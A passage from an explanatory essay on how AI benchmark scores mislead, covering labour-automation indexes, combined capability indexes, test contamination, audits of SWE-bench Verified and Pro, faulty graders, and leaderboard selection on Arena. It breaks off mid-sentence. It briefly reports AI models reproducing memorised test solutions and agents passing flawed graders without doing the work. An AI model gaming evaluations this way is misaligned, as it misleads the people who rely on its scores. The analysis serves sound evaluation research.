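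The maintainers' verdict is also a proxy. They reviewed old issues without their usual automated checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the models look worse by comparison. Nobody tracked how the accepted patches held up in use. Changes in the later sample averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study, which covered 18 tasks and used one model and METR's own reviewers. The later results may therefore not carry over to larger jobs.

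### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader criterion, whether a client would accept the work. Its 240 projects cover areas such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis, and most are past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and what the professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project. An agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge that the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

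When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, or 38 projects. By autumn 2026, the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced passable work about a fifth of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

The test set-up changed along with the models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as at most $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, $150, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. More time and software can't explain the whole rise in scores, because Opus 4.5 already had a longer limit and more programs and still scored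 under 4%. But nobody has run the 2025 agents in the 2026 set-up, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the models.

The Remote Labor Index is a useful corrective to tests with a similar purpose. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest effort setting, but completed only 2.5% of the index at medium effort. The choice of tasks probably explains far more of this gap than the effort settings do. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that experts devised, while the index leans towards multimedia work that takes people days. Either result alone could mislead readers about AI and employment.

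The index also has large omissions. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical work, tutoring and other work with clients, projects whose results take months to appear, and anything that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Each agent gets a complete brief and one try, so the index doesn't test the ability to find out what a client wants, which is much of a freelancer's skill. Agents are compared with one professional's finished work, which a second competent professional might not match every time either.

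Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. When nearly every project fails, high agreement is only weak evidence of careful evaluation, because two people who rejected every project without looking at it would agree 100% of the time.

### One number from many tests

Since different tests give such different pictures, it is tempting to combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a model that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It predicts a model's score on a test as

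score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the test, and a how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting procedure estimates all these values together from a large table of scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests. It also makes it harder for a developer to impress people with one well-chosen result.

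A single C per model makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and on the whole they do. Desai and colleagues predicted whether individual answers on pairs of benchmarks would be correct, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the prediction ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, reasoning tests differ from each other about as much as they differ from knowledge tests.

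Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. The open models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and differences in size and training may similarly explain why reasoning and knowledge correlate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts.

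Some of the common factor may also come from how the tests are scored. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Using an AI judge had the strongest effect.

Correlations like these can show that a test measures something other than what it is meant to measure. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, the question is who is strong, and the right answer is "not answerable". A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. A company could therefore improve its bias score by releasing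 a model that reasons better.

A combined index can hide differences in what models are good at. Suppose a coding test and a law test are equally difficult and separate stronger from weaker models equally well. One model gets 90% on coding and 50% on law, and another gets the reverse. A least-squares fit gives both models the same index score, C, and predicts 70% for both on each test. Every prediction is off by 20 points, and the index doesn't help a law firm choose between the two models.

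Performance on real work can be uneven in the same way. The Center for AI Safety found that projects in the Remote Labor Index that take people longer were not harder for AI agents, so a single scale of difficulty fits the results badly. Models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

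A high index value also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These tasks come from one small organisation, but they illustrate that a model can outscore every rival and earn most of the marks without meeting the standard for an employee.

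### Are rankings enough?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, which is often far more stable than the scores. Rankings were enough to drive progress because researchers who share a test can try any method and keep whatever ranks highest, with little theory and no agreement about what intelligence is. In 2012, for example, a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, by such a wide margin that much of the field soon switched to deep learning.

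Statistical theory suggested that repeatedly reusing a test set would eventually make its scores unreliable. If researchers fix k models in advance and test them on n examples, the largest error in their scores is roughly √(log k / n). If they look at each result before designing the next model, the error can grow to roughly √(k / n) in the worst case. With 50,000 test images and 1,000 models, the error is about 1 percentage point in the first case and up to about 14 in the second. By the late 2010s, researchers had been reusing the same ImageNet images for years.

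*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reusing the same test set had inflated scores. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Reuse could cause a drop of about that size in the worst case, but it was probably not the cause here. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched images for difficulty.

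This result strongly supports Hardt's side. People had optimised hard for ImageNet scores, a public proxy, for years. The absolute scores did not transfer to a nearly identical test, but better models still scored higher. The Remote Labor Index shows a similar pattern. An automated judge credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% when people gave it 6.25%, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

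A developer choosing between two training methods may only need a benchmark to rank them correctly. A hospital deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised needs to know how capable the model is in absolute terms, as does a safety team deciding whether a model is dangerous. Rankings are also most likely to be correct when the models differ a lot. Buyers most want help choosing among the very best models, where even ordinary noise makes a score a poor guide to which is better.

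A more serious difficulty is that developers of language models now train on different data, which they mostly keep secret, and some developers' data may resemble the test much more closely than others'. ImageNet competitors generally trained on the same million or so images, so a better score indicated a better method. Unequal practice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model passes 80% of PatchTest and engineers accept 60% of its passing repairs, while a rival that has practiced less on similar problems passes 70% and engineers accept 75%. The first model scores higher, but it has actually fixed 48% of the bugs and its rival about 53%.

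In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish training on leaked test questions from legitimate practice on the same kind of task. They argue that differences in practice may explain why one family of models appears to beat another, and propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Different benchmarks had often ranked the models differently, but their rankings agreed much better after the training.

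So the defence can still hold when the training data is unknown, but only with an extra step that ImageNet never needed. That step also changes the question, because it ranks models by what they could learn to do, while a customer buys the model as it is. It also requires access to the model's weights or to a service for further training it, which outsiders often lack for the leading commercial models. For those models, outsiders can't tell how much of a lead comes from practice.

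## Leaked test questions and faulty answer keys

Training on the test itself is the most extreme form of practice. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and it usually raises scores. A faulty answer key can raise or lower them. The coding benchmark SWE-bench has both problems, and their effects became so hard to separate that its high scores are hard to interpret.

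### How test material reaches a model

Developers train language models on text and code from much of the public internet, so test questions can leak into the training data without anyone cheating. PatchTest's 200 bugs came from public projects, so the repairs were online before the test existed. If a model was trained on those projects, its training data may include the repaired code word for word.

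Test material also spreads in other forms. People may translate a question, change its names or post a worked solution on a forum. A project's release notes can reveal a fix without mentioning the benchmark, or even the bug.

Training data built to resemble the test is harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 old bugs from the projects that PatchTest used, leaving out the 200 in the test. The model learns how those projects name their functions and write their checks. A programmer who joined one of the projects would learn the same things, and nobody would call that cheating. Now suppose the developer instead trains the model on 50 variations of each PatchTest bug, written by another model. This looks much more like cheating, but training data can fall anywhere between these two cases, and there is no obvious point at which it should count as a leak.

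It probably makes more sense to ask which claims the practice undermines. Training on the 10,000 old bugs was ordinary learning if the developer says only that the model is good at fixing bugs in those projects. But if the developer claims that the model is good at fixing software in general, buyers need to know whether the gain carries over to projects left out of the training. The developer's intentions don't matter here, because an accidental leak can inflate a score as much as a deliberate one.

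### Looking for leaks

The simplest check for leaked questions is to search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models, because they don't have the training data. The search also misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as the far larger GPT-4.

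Another method is to give a model part of a test item and ask for the rest. If it recites details it could not have worked out, it has almost certainly seen them. A failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the item, because a model can benefit from material it can't repeat word for word.

To measure how many points a leak adds to a score, which neither method does, researchers can write a parallel test with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, without help from language models, in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions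 took and how large the answers were. Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and up to 8 in a later one. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

Unlike the drop on ImageNet, these gaps probably don't come from a harder new test. If GSM1k had been harder than GSM8K, the leading models should have lost points too, but they scored so high on both tests that a small difference might not have shown.

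Zhang and colleagues also found that models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps. The relationship was only moderate, so memorised questions probably explain part of the gap. Practice on similar problems may explain some of the rest. Even models with large gaps could solve many of the new problems, so they had also learned something general.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

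Writing a thousand school problems takes much less work than preparing hundreds of new software repair tasks, each with its own hidden checks. Most of the evidence on SWE-bench therefore comes from auditing the existing tasks and trying to get models to recite them.

Some tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Announcements of new models soon routinely included scores on the new set. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

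The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting further gains. It audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail the task never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair fails if its author chose any other name. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things outside the task. One of these tasks came from a code change that had fixed three bugs. The model is given the report of only one bug, but the tests cover all three. The other 7 problems had miscellaneous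 faults. Reviewers in 2024 may have let narrow tests through because they look reasonable until somebody writes a different repair that works.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which it first suspected when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task is set before that version came out, so the model was using knowledge of a later release. A well-read Django programmer would also have that knowledge, but a buyer whose software is still under development has no release notes for future versions.

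To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had 15 turns to vary its approach. One AI judge rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in its questions. All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks.

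The published examples are not equally convincing. Given only the task number, Gemini produced the substance of a complaint about usernames and the exact change that fixed it, which is hard to explain unless both were in its training data. Claude quoted a comment word for word, but the comment comes from the old code that the repair deleted. Every model can read that code during the test, so having memorized it helps little. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and it wrote the official repair. Most of that repair follows from the hint, but it also handles a missing password, which the hint does not mention.

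OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not publish a count of the problems each model could recite or an estimate of how far each model's score would fall without them. It also competes with the makers of the other two models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use.

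### What a score above 84% implies

The audit does allow a rough calculation of the highest honest score. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If their tests reject every honest solution, a model that solves everything else passes 418 problems and scores 83.6%. (It would be a mistake to apply the figure of 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The audit deliberately covered problems that o3 had trouble with, and a ceiling of 41% would be about half of what models actually score.)

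Suppose a model scores 90%. It has passed 450 problems, so at least 32 of them had faulty tests. It may have remembered the repairs from training, or looked them up during the test. It may also have guessed well. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and a model that knows a project's habits could arrive at it honestly. If an honest model passes a share q of the faulty problems, its maximum becomes

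maximum = 83.6% + 16.4% × q.

The maximum is 87.7% if q is 0.25 and 91.8% if q is 0.5. Two details suggest that q is above zero. OpenAI describes the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", which is weaker than saying that every honest attempt fails. It also chose problems that o3 did not consistently solve, so o3 may have passed some of them occasionally.

A score above 84% therefore needs an explanation, but it does not prove a leak. Researchers could check for one by giving the model new tasks with equally narrow tests, based on repairs that programmers made after its training ended. If the model guesses the unstated names about as often on these tasks, it is good at guessing, but if its success rate falls sharply, memory is the better explanation.

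A score below 84% can also include points from memorized answers. A model that solves 90% of the 418 sound problems and none of the faulty ones scores about 75%. An equally skilled model that has also memorized answers to 30 of the faulty ones scores 81%, and the total doesn't show that the extra points came from memory. The 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the preceding six months.

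### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. OpenAI's search for leaks had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete official repair. The Center for AI Safety was also adopting Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would track it. Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, compared with Verified's 500 tasks, all in Python.

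About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The audit started with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined those tasks using the code and the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online discussion, contains an estimate, from an independent audit of the whole set, that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

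If every broken task rejected honest work, the maximum score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers' count. A model had already scored 80.3%, so the assumption is false for this benchmark.

One reason is that some broken tasks have tests that cover too little of what the task asks for, so an incomplete repair can pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4%. Leaving those tasks out raises the maximum to about 77% by the first count and 75% by the second, which agrees fairly well with the independent audit. Even so, the best model must have passed at least 25 to 35 tasks whose tests supposedly reject honest work.

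Leaks could account for all of them, and the reviewers may have been too strict. But leaks seemed rarer in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified, so models probably sometimes guess what a bad test requires. This is another reason to treat the 84% for SWE-bench Verified as a soft limit.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI did not recommend a specific replacement this time. It adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding agent index in mid-June.

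### Keys that err in both directions

It is tempting to hope that tests which wrongly reject work and tests which wrongly accept it will cancel out. In general they don't. Let s be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its sound solutions that the grader rejects, and f the *false-pass rate*, the share of failed or faulty work that the grader accepts. Then

score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f.

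If an answer key rejects 16% of correct solutions (r = 0.16) and passes 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2, an invented figure), a weak model that solves 30% of the tasks scores 39%, and a strong one that solves 90% scores 78%. The key raises the weak model's score by 9 points and lowers the strong model's by 12, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 38. The models keep their order because r and f are the same for both, but these rates may differ if one model has been trained more on similar tasks.

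Audits also find tests that reject correct fixes more easily than tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model had failed to solve consistently, which is a good way to find the first kind. Tests that accept bad fixes are mostly found among the problems that models pass. When METR had maintainers review passing patches from the same benchmark, the maintainers would have rejected about half.

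Mathematics benchmarks can have wrong answer keys too. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong reference answer usually lowers scores, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit and is unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. But the number of points models lost can't be estimated from the 42% alone, because an error may affect few models, and correcting a problem doesn't change the score of a model that couldn't solve it anyway.

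Tests for AI agents offer examples of both directions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build such tests. The checklist rests on two conditions: an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task.

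τ-bench, a test of customer service, broke the second condition in its airline tasks. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, so the right outcome is a database that nobody has changed. An agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of these tasks. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, some graders relied on details of live websites that had since changed, so they failed agents that had done the work. Zhu and colleagues found that faults like these can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Builders can catch the τ-bench fault cheaply by running an agent that does nothing and seeing whether it scores zero.

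### Private, refreshed and audited tests

The obvious remedy for leaks is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026, and said that private datasets made up most of the index for the first time. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that they account for 60% of the score, including tests whose answers are hidden. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* are consistent with this. The four tests labeled as private in its *AI Model Evaluations* carry 50%, and a physics test that its makers grade on their own server carries another 10%.

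In the new version, the gap between the leader and the best open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, although Kimi's developer had not yet released its weights. IT之家 attributed the wider gap to private questions removing points that models had gained by optimising for public ones.

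That explanation may be partly right, but it fits the details poorly. According to the article, two tests had the widest gaps. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Artificial Analysis labels neither test as private. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, so it alone accounts for about 3 points of the 12-point gap. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, Kimi scored 25.5%, almost the same as the 25.7% scored by Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

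Version 5 also replaced several tests and changed their weights, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the wider gap came from secrecy. Some of the new public tests may have had less time to leak. The ranking also kept changing as new models came out. A day after the launch, Artificial Analysis put Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon in first place.

Secrecy also has a serious drawback, because outsiders cannot inspect the questions. An independent auditor could go through all of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because anyone can read them. In a private test, a flaw like the `get_annotation` problem remains until the owner looks for it. FrontierMath, most of which is unpublished, had already been in use since late 2024 by the time Epoch AI released its corrected version.

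Model developers may also have access to a private test. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI, which had funded the FrontierMath benchmark, had access to a large part of its problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. Even without such a deal, anyone testing a commercial model usually has to send the questions to its developer's servers. Buyers then have to trust the test owner's answer key and the developer's promise not to train on the questions.

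Publishing a sample of the questions is a partial solution. Artificial Analysis links to public samples of two of its private tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. Readers can judge the style and quality of the sampled questions, but they have to assume that the hidden ones are as good.

Regularly adding new questions to a test reduces the need to keep it secret. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming contests, so an evaluator can count only those that appeared after a model's training ended. Leaked answers then can't explain the model's score, though practice on older problems still can, since contest problems resemble one another.

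Refreshing a benchmark makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of its index between January and November 2026, and there is little to learn from comparing a score of 50 on one version with a score of 50 on another. The company now publishes a separate Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale.

Both private and refreshed tests still need audits. According to the same version history, the coding test SciCode had a 60-second time limit, which failed slow but correct code. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds in September 2026 and regraded the models, then dropped SciCode from the index in October. In November it regraded every model on the physics test after its creators made the grading more robust.

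Audits are becoming cheaper because models can now read through tasks, tests and failed attempts at a scale that was previously impractical, but audits still need people. On SWE-bench Pro, engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories that OpenAI's agents had flagged in only 74% of cases, and the engineers were more than twice as likely to pick out tests that let incomplete work through. Such tests inflate scores, so developers have little reason to complain about them. To find them, auditors have to read a sample of the passing answers, starting with those from the top-scoring model.

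## Leaderboards and the selection of the best result

A leaderboard can mislead even when its test has sound questions, a correct answer key and no leaks, because developers choose which results to publish. They can usually pick from several versions of a model, repeated runs of each version, and different harness settings. A developer who reports only the highest score can climb the leaderboard without improving anything.

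### The best of 27

Suppose a developer has k versions of a model, all with a true rating of 1,200, and a test that measures each one with a normally distributed error. The standard deviation of the error is 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will on average be

1,200 + 10 × m(k),

where m(k) is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. The best of 27 therefore appears about 20 points better than it is. Most of the inflation comes early, since the first ten versions already yield 15 points.

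This is the normal selection model from earlier with no variation in quality, so the winner's whole lead is luck. If the versions differed in quality, part of the lead would be real and the developer would be right to release the winner, but its published rating would still be too high.

Testing the chosen version again and publishing only the second result removes the selection bias, because the error in that result had no influence on the choice. Pooling the old and new results only reduces the bias. If selection added 20 points to a score based on 1,000 votes, about 5 of those points would remain after pooling those votes with another 3,000.

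### From votes to ratings

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Each contest is called a battle. The site needs no answer key, and visitors keep supplying new prompts.

Ranking the models by their share of wins would favour those that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

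P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* how the site estimates the models' strengths. Each battle is recorded as a result and a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that best fit all the results at once. On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of its battles against the lower-rated model, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

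The same formula implies that the standard error of a rating is roughly 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength. That is 11 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, and 6 points at 3,000. The standard deviation of 10 points in the example is therefore realistic for a newly listed model.

The regression behind the ratings also assumes that the results are a fair sample of each model's battles, which they are not if a provider can discard its unlucky versions. It further assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C, which can fail when the prompts change. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order, because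 the retired model's record reflected only the old mix.

### Private tests and unequal access

That simulation was a small part of the paper, the most thorough audit of the site so far. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers, with the leaderboard's history from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 to look for models that providers were testing privately.

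Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Providers could see the private scores and publish only the version they preferred. The scores of Meta's 27 versions never became public, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much it gained from this choice.

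To estimate the effect of selecting the best result, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the leaderboard's operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

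LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct. With intervals of about ±21 points, two identical copies would typically differ by about 12 points, so the 17-point difference is unremarkable. But a developer who publishes the higher-scoring copy exploits that noise.

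The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These can't both be right, since more versions give more chances of a high score. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible. LMArena also expects the bias to vanish as people vote on the released model. The bias does shrink, but it is largest at launch, when most of the press coverage appears.

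LMArena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues call the practice undisclosed. LMArena also promises to "explicitly state" in a future policy that everyone may test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy was not entirely clear on this point.

Private versions also give a provider more data, because every battle sends it a real user's prompt. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena counters that open models made up 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly over which models count as open, since the paper's two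 open categories add up to 38.6%. It doesn't affect the estimate that OpenAI and Google together received about two-fifths of the data.

Part of the imbalance was deliberate. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. LMArena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

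### Does training on Arena data help?

Old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much a developer might gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples drawn from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

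| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not improve, and the paper takes this as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena.

LMArena objects that this experiment used no human votes. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection and cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and LMArena's rankings. That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it was measured across existing models and might no longer hold after training on Arena data.

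Training on Arena data may also have improved the model's general chat ability rather than overfitting it to Arena, since the data consists of people's real questions to chatbots. MMLU would barely measure such an improvement, so a set of conversations from a different chatbot service would have been a better comparison. The experiment does show that Arena data can greatly help a developer do well on Arena-like prompts, which gives developers with more access to it a real advantage.

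### The rules since 2025

LMArena has changed how it runs its leaderboard. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July the site tightened its filter for repeated prompts and improved its method for giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. The new weights widened the uncertainty intervals, so more models now tie. The changelog also records that, since September 2025, a model that its provider first tested anonymously carries the label "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release.

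Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers can still test several versions privately, see the results and withdraw the versions they don't want. The rules include neither of the changes that Singh and colleagues had requested, which were to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three at a time. Readers can see from the "preliminary" label that luck may have affected a score, but a provider that tests 27 private versions still learns more about voters' tastes than a provider that tests one.

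### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, shortly after the 27 private tests. In its announcement, Meta promoted the mid-sized model, Maverick, with an LMArena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That rating put it in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that the differences between neighbouring models are often marginal.

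In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Meta denied having trained on benchmarks. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

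Luck probably explains little of a fall from 2nd to 32nd. Voters may really have liked the experimental version that much, and if so, a second round of votes on it would have confirmed its high rating. The rating was misleading because it belonged to a model that customers couldn't get. When Arena lists a model before its general release, it now requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical, and it removes the model if they differ.

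### What style control corrects

Arena's voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. To separate this from the quality of the content, Li and colleagues added measures of style to the regression, so that the log-odds of A beating B become

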